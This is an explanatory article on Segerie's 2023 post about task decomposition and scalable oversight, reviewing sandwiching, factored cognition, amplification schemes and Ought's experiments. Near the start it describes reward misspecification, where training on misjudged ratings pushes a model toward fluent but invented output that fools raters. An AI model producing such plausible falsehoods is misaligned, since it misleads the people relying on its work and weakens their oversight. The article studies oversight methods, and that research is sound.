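# Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's 2023 assessment of task decomposition for scalable oversight

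## The post and the ideas it explains

Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for them to evaluate unaided. One candidate is task decomposition, which means splitting a hard task into smaller ones, having somebody do each, and combining the answers. In *AGISF Week 4*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's informal research appears, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who teaches AI safety in Paris, asked how far this approach can go.

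Segerie adapted the text from a session at ENS Ulm, the École normale supérieure in Paris, on 16 March 2023. AGISF is short for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course whose fourth unit covers this subject. GreaterWrong's *Charbel-Raphaël*, a mirror of his LessWrong profile, dates the post to 25 July 2023 and shows no comments. Segerie says at the start that his summary is "not purely agnostic" and is not official course material. The official page, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4*, has the same definition of scalable oversight word for word and many of the same readings, but it lists nothing on process supervision (rewarding a model for each step of its reasoning instead of only for the final answer, as is usual), which takes up the last part of Segerie's post.

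Segerie headed the AI safety unit of the French non-profit EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024 and was the main teacher of its Turing Seminar, a university course. *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit*, by Dana, Segerie and Berthet, describes the course as an adaptation of AGISF. According to *CV Segerie 2026*, he co-founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety) in 2024 and directs it.

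The post is mainly a tutorial in which Segerie explains other people's proposals, often in their own words. He gives his own view in one short section headed "My opinion", where he calls the question open and doubts one of the assumptions behind it.

### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Developers train language models partly on feedback from people who rate the models' outputs, and training makes the kinds of output that earned high ratings more frequent. If raters misjudge an output, training reinforces their mistake. To someone scoring summaries of a novel they haven't read, a fluent summary with an invented subplot looks as good as an accurate one, perhaps better. A model trained on such scores will drift towards whatever impresses people who haven't read the book. In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie classifies this as reward misspecification, where a system optimises for the wrong objective,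 and he presents scalable oversight as a way to prevent it.

Instead of using ratings, one could train the model to copy finished human solutions. Segerie drew much of his framework from *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, by Ought, a non-profit that studied how to break reasoning into parts. The paper argues that copying won't work in general, because the training data can only be as good as the solutions people can produce. Rewarding whatever seems good removes this limit but brings back the original problem, because on the tasks that matter here, a solution can seem good without being good.

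Methods for supervising work that nobody can judge are hard to test, because nobody can tell whether they worked. Sandwiching gets around this by testing them on work that experts can judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) took the idea from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts check the results only at the end. In Cotra's example, non-clinicians try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a doctor or consulting the medical literature. If doctors later confirm that they succeeded, there is some reason to trust their method on tasks that no expert can check.

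Bowman and colleagues ran an experiment much smaller than this design. Ten people, hired through the data-labelling company Surge AI, answered multiple-choice questions with four options each. Five worked on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. The other five worked on QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of about 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, although reading a story takes 15 to 30 minutes. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an assistant (a language model with 52 billion parameters) and then a different 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from the MMLU group, who scored 84% unaided, and one from the QuALITY group, who scored 89% unaided, because both beat the model.

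| Who answered | Exam questions (MMLU) | Timed reading (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

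People using the model did better than either people or the model alone on both tasks. The size of the improvement is less certain on the exam questions. Four unaided people voting together matched the best-prompted model, and the accuracy of their vote rose from 66% to 78% with the assistant. With 100 questions in each condition, the standard error of that difference is about six points, so the 12-point gain is only suggestive. The 36-point gain on the stories is far too large to be sampling noise.

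Segerie's summary of this experiment in *AGISF Week 4* is imprecise in important ways. He writes that non-expert overseers gave feedback to align the model and were generally successful, but the model stayed fixed throughout and the participants only talked to it. He also concludes that experts cannot yet tell when their oversight is wrong, but no experts took part. The researchers scored the answers against existing answer keys and took the expert figures from earlier publications, and they describe both departures as deliberate relaxations of the sandwiching design. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which would be impossible in the situation sandwiching is supposed to imitate.

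He is right about the overconfidence, at least at the top of the scale. The vote of four assisted people reached its maximum confidence, 99%, on 84 of the exam questions, but Bowman and colleagues found that only 81% of those answers were correct. On the stories, 88% of the 89 answers given with maximum confidence were correct. Some participants had accepted false statements from the model because the statements sounded plausible and they knew too little to check them. With assistance, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy doubled on the exam questions, from 6 points to 12, but shrank on the stories, from 17 to 7.

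The participants drifted towards task decomposition, although the experiment was not a test of it. On the exam questions, they found it useful to ask for single facts and definitions before asking about the whole problem. They also found it useful to put each of the four options to the model as a separate true-or-false question, wiping its memory in between. One participant, given a question about a deed that restricts building plots to two acres, began by pasting in the whole case, and the model answered with a term that was not among the four options. After wiping its memory, the participant asked what a negative covenant is, then what an affirmative covenant is, then about the remaining options. After another reset, the participant pasted the case in again and asked which of the four terms applied. A helper can answer the small questions about single terms without knowing what they are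 for. The participant asking them still saw the entire problem, whereas the central idea of Segerie's post is to do without a person who sees all of it.

### Factored cognition and its central hypothesis

Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines factored cognition as breaking sophisticated reasoning "into many small and mostly independent tasks". In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie presents the central hypothesis as a question, asking whether people can solve difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who do not know the big picture. *Task Decomposition*, a later textbook chapter from his organisation, CeSIA, says that the parts of a good decomposition must themselves break into parts, workers must be able to do them separately, and somebody must be able to put the results back together. Its example is summarising a book, where a worker condenses one paragraph without needing to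 know the rest.

Segerie names Ought as the main organisation on this agenda. He describes Elicit, Ought's search engine for researchers, which splits a literature review into subtasks and offers a tool for each. He values it as a way to watch how people work with such tools. He does not say whether factored cognition had worked when Ought tried it with people, although relevant material was available. GreaterWrong's *Ought*, an index of posts about the organisation, lists a July 2020 report on solving mathematics problems by relay, published three years before Segerie's post.

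Segerie's own illustration is a thought experiment in which someone with no knowledge of theoretical physics has 15 minutes to work out what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. (Supersymmetry is a proposed symmetry between two classes of particle.) Working alone, the person fails. They then get 100 assistants, each with the knowledge of an average person and 15 minutes to do research and report back. Next, each of those assistants gets 100 assistants of their own. Segerie calls each step amplification, and repeating it iterated amplification. He asks whether the layperson could answer after one step or two, but does not answer the question himself.

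After two steps there are 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers. At 15 minutes each, they put in about 2,525 person-hours, a little over a year of full-time work for one person. Most people need longer than that to get from no physics to supersymmetry, so two steps seem too few even if no effort were wasted, and a great deal would be, since thousands of people would be looking up the same basic terms. A third step would add another million workers and raise the total to about 250,000 hours, which is more than enough labour.

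Time is a constraint as well as labour. A worker who has 15 minutes and receives 100 reports can spend nine seconds on each, which leaves no time to write the questions. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, the source of Segerie's list of amplification schemes, describes a partial remedy called pointers. The worker refers to a long document by a number, passes that number on to others, and opens only the parts they need. The top worker's shift would also end long before two layers of assistants had finished. Ought's preferred fix is to stop the clock during the wait and let a fresh worker take over from written notes.

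### The three conditions and the universality threshold

Segerie takes from Ought the idea of a scalable mechanism, a way of organising work that produces better solutions as it gets more resources. This is hard to achieve. In large companies, for example, adding people can stop helping or even do harm. To make the problem tractable, he repeats three simplifying assumptions, which are that all workers are well motivated, that each is available only for a short time, say 15 minutes, and that all have the same background knowledge.

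Segerie does not give the reasons for these assumptions, which are in Ought's original. Assuming good motivation sets aside the problem of getting workers to want what their employer wants. Short shifts look like a perverse way to run an organisation, but Ought chose them mainly with machine learning in mind. If people can do hard thinking in 15-minute pieces, a model can learn the pieces. Equal knowledge lets Ought treat the worker, called H, as a mathematical function that takes in a string of text and returns another within 15 minutes. H majored in computer science and has no other special knowledge. Since every H is alike and none remembers the last task, it makes no difference which one gets the question.

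Organising people then becomes a problem in algorithm design. Let f(x, n) be a procedure that takes a task x and may call on H up to n times. Ought asks whether there is a simple f such that, for every task x and every rival method g, some n makes f(x, n) at least as good a solution as the one g gives. The number of workers may vary with the task, but the procedure must be the same for all tasks. Ought concedes that the question is imprecise. People cannot tell which of two solutions to a complex task is better just by looking at them, which is the problem that scalable oversight started from, and one could also cheat by building the answers into f.

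If the answer were yes, H would be above what Ought calls a universality threshold, the level of ability beyond which enough amplification could solve any task. Ought thinks it reasonable to expect that people are not above it. If they were, enough well-organised people working 15-minute shifts could match every institution and tool that humanity might ever develop, and nothing that now takes years of study would really require it. Ought keeps the goal anyway because aiming for it may lead to systems that scale well for a long way before they stop.

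In *AGISF Week 4*, Segerie instead suggests that the threshold might lie between the median person and Einstein, and that certain areas of knowledge may stay out of reach. He imagines an assistant with Einstein's ability at 25, ten years to work and a talent for delegating research, and thinks that amplification starting from this assistant could yield a large part of modern science. That may be so, but in ten years a worker can learn a field, form hunches and remember what failed, and the hypothesis is about workers who can do none of this.

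### Iteration and recursion

Segerie explains two of the ten amplification schemes on Ought's list. One is iteration, in which each assistant researches during a 15-minute shift and spends the last five minutes writing a summary for the next assistant to continue from. Ought writes a chain of three as H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where the number is how many calls remain and the innermost assistant starts with no notes. With Segerie's timings, a third of all labour goes into writing summaries, not counting the time spent reading them. Anything an assistant understood but did not write down is lost.

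In recursion, each worker acts as a manager and delegates. Ought's worked example is 351 × 5019. The top worker asks one helper for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks another for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. A third helper adds these two numbers and one more 5019 to get 1,761,669. Any helper may delegate in turn. To keep the tree from growing indefinitely, every question has a budget of further calls, and whoever asks a sub-question decides how much of the budget it may use. The physics example is also recursion, despite the name iterated amplification. The repeated step is giving helpers to the helpers, and nobody passes notes along a line.

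A chain is limited by what fits into the notes, while a tree depends heavily on the worker at the top, who must choose a sensible split before knowing much about the problem. Careless workers can also pass a wrong answer up from the middle of the tree. Ought points out that either scheme, once it has pointers, can in principle carry out any computation, since each worker need only perform a single step of a program. It is uncertain whether people who never spend more than 15 minutes on a problem could work out what the program should be for a subject like supersymmetry, which, unlike multiplication, has no known method for splitting it up.

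## Segerie's verdict and his three doubts

Segerie opens the "My opinion" section of *AGISF Week 4* by asking whether people can complete any task by splitting it into short, context-free pieces of work and combining enough of them. If so, humans are above the universality threshold. In favour, he argues that humanity managed to go to the Moon, though no individual can do it alone. He still considers the question open, and his intuition is that "the hypothesis of same background knowledge may be false".

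He backs the intuition with three examples. Sorting a list takes a minimum number of sequential steps. Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat a team of thousands in an online game in 1999. And GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably perform worse than its much larger successor GPT-3 even with the best techniques for step-by-step reasoning. He ends by saying that even if the hypothesis is false, decomposition remains useful for verifying the output of human-level systems.

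Equal background knowledge is a strange thing to doubt, because Ought introduced it only as a simplifying assumption. Human workers differ in what they know, but copies of one language model have the same knowledge, as Segerie points out when he discusses OpenAI's system for summarising books, which uses a single model throughout. His examples make more sense as doubts about the central hypothesis as a whole. The sorting example is about whether work can run in parallel. The chess game and the GPT-2 comparison are about how good each worker has to be, which is the question behind the universality threshold.

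### The Moon argument

The Moon landing shows that a project can succeed even if nobody involved could do all of it. Factored cognition depends on this, but also on much more. The engineers who built the rockets had trained for years in different specialities, worked on the same component for months or years, and could ask a colleague what a part was for. To apply the example to Segerie's question, one would have to show that a tree of 15-minute workers could replace each of those engineers. The argument also generalizes from one task to every task.

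If anything, the Moon example supports his doubt about background knowledge better than the three examples he lists under that doubt. Reaching the Moon took people who knew different things, so a crowd of identical generalists might not manage it. A defender of factored cognition could reply that generalists can look things up, but then much of the work in the tree would go into teaching workers who leave after 15 minutes.

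### Serial tasks

Segerie writes that sorting a list of n items needs at least log(n) serial steps. Suppose workers compare two items at a time, and each item can take part in only one comparison per round. After one round, what a worker knows about an item's rank depends on at most two items. After two rounds it depends on at most four, and after r rounds on at most 2^r. Nobody can be sure which item is smallest until the answer depends on all n, so r must be at least the base-2 logarithm of n. A million items therefore need at least 20 rounds, since 2^20 is 1,048,576.

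Counting comparisons gives a stricter minimum. Sorting a million items takes about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and only half a million pairs fit into a round, so sorting them takes at least 37 rounds. A standard method from the 1960s does it in 210. Parallel work therefore replaces 18.5 million consecutive comparisons with 210 rounds, which makes sorting a poor example of its limits. And if a worker can take in 100 items at once, like the manager with 100 assistants in the physics example, the first argument gives a minimum of only three rounds.

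An example of a strongly serial task, by contrast, is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a huge fixed number whose factors nobody knows, and repeating this with the result a million times. There is no known way to get the last result without computing the earlier ones, so a second worker would have nothing to do.

Even this doesn't rule out task decomposition, because small pieces of work need not happen at the same time. The squaring chain fails CeSIA's test that workers can do the parts separately, but iteration handles it easily, with notes containing only one number and a count of the steps so far. The relay takes as long as a single tireless worker would, so decomposition saves no time here. For research, a more serious worry is losing whatever doesn't fit into the notes, but that has little to do with log(n).

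### Kasparov versus the World

The 1999 game began on 21 June on Microsoft's MSN Gaming Zone and ended four months later, when the World resigned after 62 moves. Kasparov had 12 hours for each move. Four teenage advisers, all strong players, then had 12 hours to publish recommendations, and anyone could take part in the 18 hours of discussion and voting. The World played whichever move got the most votes. Nielsen writes in *Kasparov versus the World* that about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted during the game, and that a typical move drew more than 5,000 votes. On one move, 2.4% of the votes were for illegal moves.

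Segerie concludes that better heuristics matter more than parallelization. Kasparov did beat the World, but amplification is meant to make a group outperform its members, and by that standard the game looks like a success, which is how Nielsen reads it. None of the World's contributors was as strong as Kasparov and the average voter was far weaker, yet together they produced one of the strongest games ever played. Kasparov said he often couldn't tell who was winning, though he was also reading the World's public discussion forum while he played. Computer analysis has since shown that the World could still have drawn at move 53, but its next move gave up the draw.

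An earlier World team had lost badly to Anatoly Karpov, another former champion, and Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser, kept a public tree of possible moves and replies, with the best arguments for and against each line. She gathered ideas from the forum and from grandmasters. The World played her recommendation on every move between 10 and 50. She also recommended the losing 54th move, when another adviser's suggestion would have held the draw.

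A strong tournament player who commented on the essay thought Kasparov was really playing Krush and the grandmaster Alexander Khalifman, while the silly votes were scattered over so many moves that they did no harm. He also thought that at one move a day, three grandmasters analysing together would be favourites against Kasparov, although each would be clearly weaker than him individually. If he is right, the game still shows amplification, but of a few experts with plenty of time rather than of a crowd.

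Voting on whole moves hardly tests decomposition, because every voter could see the whole board and chose a complete move. Nobody was doing a small piece of the job without context. Krush's tree comes closer to decomposition. A person can examine one line of play without knowing about the others, and the value of a position follows from the values of the positions it can lead to. But a chess position offers roughly 30 moves, so checking every line three half-moves deep means looking at about 27,000 positions, more than twice the 10,101 workers in Segerie's thought experiment. Somebody has to decide which lines to ignore, and Segerie is right that this takes good heuristics.

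The World has since done better. On 4 April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, began a game against anyone who wanted to join, and it ended in a draw after 32 moves (Michigan Public, 2025). About 143,000 people took part, guided by five coaches (TarjeiJS, *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess*). Carlsen thought he was slightly better early on, but that afterwards "they didn't give me a single chance". The World nearly lost the game on move five, when 35% voted for a move that loses a piece and the sound alternative won by 700 votes. This game has the same weakness as evidence, because people again voted on whole moves with expert advice, but it is no longer safe to assume that the champion wins.

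### GPT-2, GPT-3 and prompting

Segerie offers no measurement for his claim about GPT-2. The prompting gains he reports elsewhere in *AGISF Week 4* come from GPT-3. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems. Least-to-most prompting has the model list easier subproblems first and then solve them in order, using each answer in the next. With this method, the model scored 99.7% on SCAN, which tests whether a model can translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. It scored 16.2% with ordinary chain of thought, in which it writes out its reasoning before the answer. These benchmarks are now outdated, but the gains were startling at the time because they required no retraining.

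Segerie is probably right that no prompt would have lifted GPT-2 to GPT-3's level. But it doesn't follow that people are below the universality threshold, since GPT-2 could be below it whether or not people are. Chain of thought is also a loose analogy for factored cognition, because the model rereads everything it has written so far. That makes it more like one worker given more time than many workers who each see a fragment.

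### Compounding errors and voting

Weak workers' mistakes also add up. *Iterated Amplification*, another chapter of the CeSIA textbook, describes a hypothetical process made of ten decisions, each of which goes wrong 1% of the time. If any failure ruins the result, the process succeeds with probability 0.99^10 and fails 9.6% of the time. With 100 decisions it fails 63% of the time, and with a million it has essentially no chance of succeeding.

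The chapter lists majority voting among the remedies. If three workers make each decision independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance of at least one wrong majority in ten such decisions is then about 0.3%. Tripling the labour thus cuts failures by a factor of about 30. But if all three workers tend to make the same mistake, as copies of one model might, the extra votes help very little.

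Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this to an extreme with the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks. Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy saw the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. This is a version of Ought's iteration scheme in which each shift lasts a single move and each copy passes complete notes to the next.

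For each move, the system collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right one wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). If a model errs once in 1,000 moves, a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, and the full chain succeeds 99.9% of the time. A model that errs once in 100 moves would finish only about 34% of the time with the same lead, but 99% of the time with a lead of four. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long chains need only slightly more voting per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all of the roughly one million moves without an error.

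The system needed mistakes to be largely independent, and they mostly were. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move went wrong in both. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the chunks of text a model works in), because a rambling answer usually meant the model was confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens had an error rate of around 10%. Even so, one move took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

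The voting formula gives a precise version of Segerie's remark that some amplification techniques only start to work above a certain level of capability. With a lead of three, voting raises a worker's accuracy from 60% to 77%, but lowers it from 40% to 23%. Accuracy also depends on the size of the piece, so cutting a task more finely can bring a weak model above the 50% it needs for voting to help. In the Hanoi experiment, the reasoning model o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, yet GPT-4.1 mini with voting reached the same reliability for thousands of dollars less. This is some evidence against the lesson Segerie draws from GPT-2, at least for work that somebody has already cut into easy steps.

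The experiment's main limitation is that the prompt contained the strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish such execution from insight, and they leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can break down this way. They also tried a version in which agents propose and vote on how to split a problem, and they report promising results on multiplying large numbers. But multiplication, like the Hanoi puzzle, has a known method. The Hanoi experiment does show that a long chain of dependent steps is not an obstacle in itself when the notes are complete and somebody knows what the steps should be.

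### Teams of agents

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop, using tools and reacting to what they return. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some teams had a coordinator, some had members who talked to each other, some had both, and in the rest the members worked alone and the system simply joined their outputs. Teams and single agents had the same total compute budget.

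| Task | One agent | Best team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting plans in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

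The changes are relative to the single agent's score. Across all tasks and types of team, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents made almost no difference on average, though it helped a great deal on some tasks. Financial analysis splits naturally, because one agent can read company filings while another reads the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the materials, craft. A single agent could see everything it needed, so when the teams gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, the work they added was mostly coordination.

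Kim and colleagues conclude that sequential dependence determines whether a team helps. This fits Segerie's worry about serial tasks, but six benchmarks are too few to confirm it. They also found that teams tend to do worse than a single agent once that agent scores above about 45%. The single agent scored 56.8% on the Minecraft task, so its high starting score could explain part of the loss there. The best teams improved on all three tasks where the single agent scored below 45%, but on only one of the three where it scored higher. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 problems per configuration.

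Dividing a fixed budget among several agents leaves each with less, but amplification is meant to increase the total. The Minecraft result shows that splitting a short sequential job wastes effort, not that a relay with more labour would fail. The Hanoi relay succeeded on a far longer sequence. It divided its task by time, handed over the full state at every step and voted on each move, whereas the Minecraft teams divided theirs by role and had to piece the state together from messages.

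Kim and colleagues report that teams whose members work alone amplify errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator, but these figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents. Error amplification had no significant effect on predicted performance once the statistical model included other features of the team.

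Useful team size also seems to have a limit. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, on web development tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. Token use does not show whether the larger teams built better software, but the result matches Segerie's observation that adding people to a large company can stop helping.

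### The fallback

Segerie gives no argument for his claim that decomposition would still help to verify the output of human-level systems, but it is plausible. Checking a proof line by line is easier than finding it, and a checker who looks at a single step may catch a mistake without being able to do the rest. Still, this leaves decomposition with a much smaller role, since a human expert with enough time can usually judge the work of such systems anyway. Decomposition would make the checking easier or let people who know less do it, but it would not help with the harder cases that motivated scalable oversight.

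Some errors also appear only when the parts are read together. Two clauses of a contract can each be sound but contradict each other, and a checker who sees one clause at a time will approve both unless someone thinks to ask about that pair.

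## Experiments that tested decomposition

Ought tested factored cognition with people between 2018 and 2020, then moved on to language models. The early experiments were small. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes the work up to then as exploratory, meant to improve its software, strategies and choice of questions rather than to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

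### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran a relay on mathematics problems for Ought, with input from Owain Evans and using an idea of Buck Shlegeris's. Ought wrote it up in July 2020. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles solved by writing programs. A simple one asks for the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Most of the puzzles require both a mathematical insight and working code.

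Ought built an app called Relay for these sessions. The first player saw only the problem and had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Each new player then took over the document and editor for ten minutes. The chain ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website could confirm.

The 103 volunteers worked for a total of 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, whereas the relay used 12 hours of labour for each problem it solved. That comparison is unfair to the relay because many chains stopped early. Only 25 of the 40 had more than five players, and the average problem received only 72 minutes of work. Nobody timed people working alone under the same conditions, so Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced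 players is "probably" less efficient.

The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten-minute turn. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player got furthest when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Factored cognition needs this kind of job, but someone has to understand the problem well enough to define it.

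Every player in the relay could read the whole problem, whereas participants in Mosaic, another of Ought's apps, each saw only one sub-question, which made it a closer test of the hypothesis. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour Mosaic sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. They mostly answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The sessions took about 50 person-hours, including strategy discussions.

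### Judging arguments about film reviews

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work of answering questions to dividing up the work of evaluating answers. Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, linked this to a change in the kind of AI training its experiments were meant to imitate, from copying people's work to rewarding good answers. In one version, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album while reading at most 650 characters. Two experts who could read the whole review proposed answers, but one of them was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask sub-questions, which other judges settled in the same way, until a judge had to choose an answer without asking any. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) conceded that Ought had not yet shown that this worked reliably, and that participants did not arrive at good strategies by themselves.

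Ought's next experiment, described in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), used fixed arguments. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a "root claim" about it. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false, and then argued for it even if it was false, using subclaims and short quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, chose quotes that undermined the argument.

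Each judge saw one step of an argument, without the review, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 of rebuttal. At depth 2, some judges saw one subclaim with its quotes and rebuttals, while others saw the root claim with all its subclaims and estimated how likely the root claim was if the subclaims were true. An argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 arguments and analysed 49 of the arguments in full, with at least four people judging each step of those 49.

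| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%. Depth 0 tested whether judges could guess the truth from the claim alone. They couldn't, and got 20 of 51 right when they had to pick true or false.

The other rows overstate the method's performance because Ought tuned its decision rule after seeing the data. To turn several estimates into one verdict, it had to decide how much weight to give the sceptics and what probability counted as a pass. It chose both separately for each depth, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping false ones rare. The depth 2 rule in effect required every judge of a step to give it a probability of at least about 23%. Judges disagreed so much about the same step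 that the choice of rule greatly affected accuracy. Using the 25th-percentile estimate with a 50% threshold lowers accuracy to 59%, and using the median with a 75% threshold lowers it to 55%.

The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because the idea depends on extra levels helping. Here the second level made almost no difference (33 of 51 right at depth 1, 34 of 49 at depth 2), although some depth-2 judges had more text to read. Ought acknowledged that its results did not distinguish the two depths, and suggested that a deeper tree might show a difference.

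One false claim concerned a film banned in China. Slightly simplified, the root claim was that the reviewer was glad the film's political statement had spread around the world despite the ban. It had four subclaims:

- The reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
- The reviewer emphasises its criticism of Chinese communism.
- The reviewer describes its politically charged reception.
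- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

Some judges checked each subclaim against its quotes. Others took all four subclaims as given and judged whether the root claim followed. The reviewer was pleased with the film's artistic take on history, but the root claim still seems to follow because there is a political message and the reviewer is pleased that the film is getting out. All four subclaims could be true and the root claim still false, so judges could catch the mistake only at the last step, and they missed it. The opposing expert couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review, and no quote states that evidence is missing.

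Other errors came from losing the context. A false claim that a film was about high-school activists rested on quotes calling them "kids" and "brats". The full review suggested that they were older, and one was a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered to fit in a 200-character rebuttal. True claims failed for similar reasons, because a reviewer can spend a paragraph making a film sound good without stating it in any one sentence.

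Ought reported several limitations. Its own employees wrote the claims and the arguments, knew the purpose of the experiment, and had instructions to choose claims that suited depth-2 trees. The claims stayed close to the text, so the results may not apply to harder inferences. The instructions to judges changed slightly during the experiment. Many judges saw several steps of the same argument, although Ought excluded judgments from people who reported that this had influenced them.

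Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The only comment was from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment. Dai called the experiments not very conclusive and asked what had become of the promised follow-ups, but nobody replied.

### Ought's turn to language models

Ought started building Elicit, the research assistant that Segerie describes. Stuhlmüller called it the natural continuation of the work with human participants, now that language models could do the small tasks. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of using language models this way on three jobs that involve reading scientific papers.

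A developer starts with a crude split of the task, runs it on papers with known answers, and looks for the step that went wrong. They then improve that step, perhaps by splitting it further, and try again. The starting point was Elicit's existing method, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and another (text-davinci-002, from the GPT-3 family) answered from that paragraph alone.

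| Task | Test items | Elicit's method | Best revised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each trial compare? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

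Not all of the large gains came from decomposition. On the first task, Reppert and colleagues also tried a simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It got 45 of 48 papers right (94%), against 47 for the elaborate program. On describing the placebo, the word search scored 10%, a single prompt containing the paper scored 30%, and the decomposition scored 65%. The improvement over the single prompt is the study's best evidence that splitting the work helped. On the treatment question, much of the improvement came from showing the model an expert's worked examples. Adding a step to prune the selected paragraphs lowered the score from 61% to 54%.

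The placebo program used two methods. The first checked each paragraph for signs of a placebo and pooled the results. The second listed the groups in the trial and checked whether any was a placebo group, much as a researcher would. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first method. Reppert and colleagues thought their decompositions helped mainly by letting the model make better use of long documents. Current models can read a whole paper at once, so much of that advantage has probably gone.

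The developers had the right answers throughout, so this did not test supervision of work that nobody can judge. Answering the parts correctly also doesn't guarantee a correct whole. In a study by Press and colleagues that Reppert and colleagues review, models got about 40% of compound questions wrong even though they had answered every sub-question correctly. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that must book one restaurant to suit a whole group. Asking for preferences and booking a table are both harmless steps, but an agent that books every suggestion before looking for the overlap ends up with many unwanted reservations.

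Elicit outlived the research programme. In September 2023, two months after Segerie's post, it separated from Ought and became a public-benefit corporation.

### Summarising books

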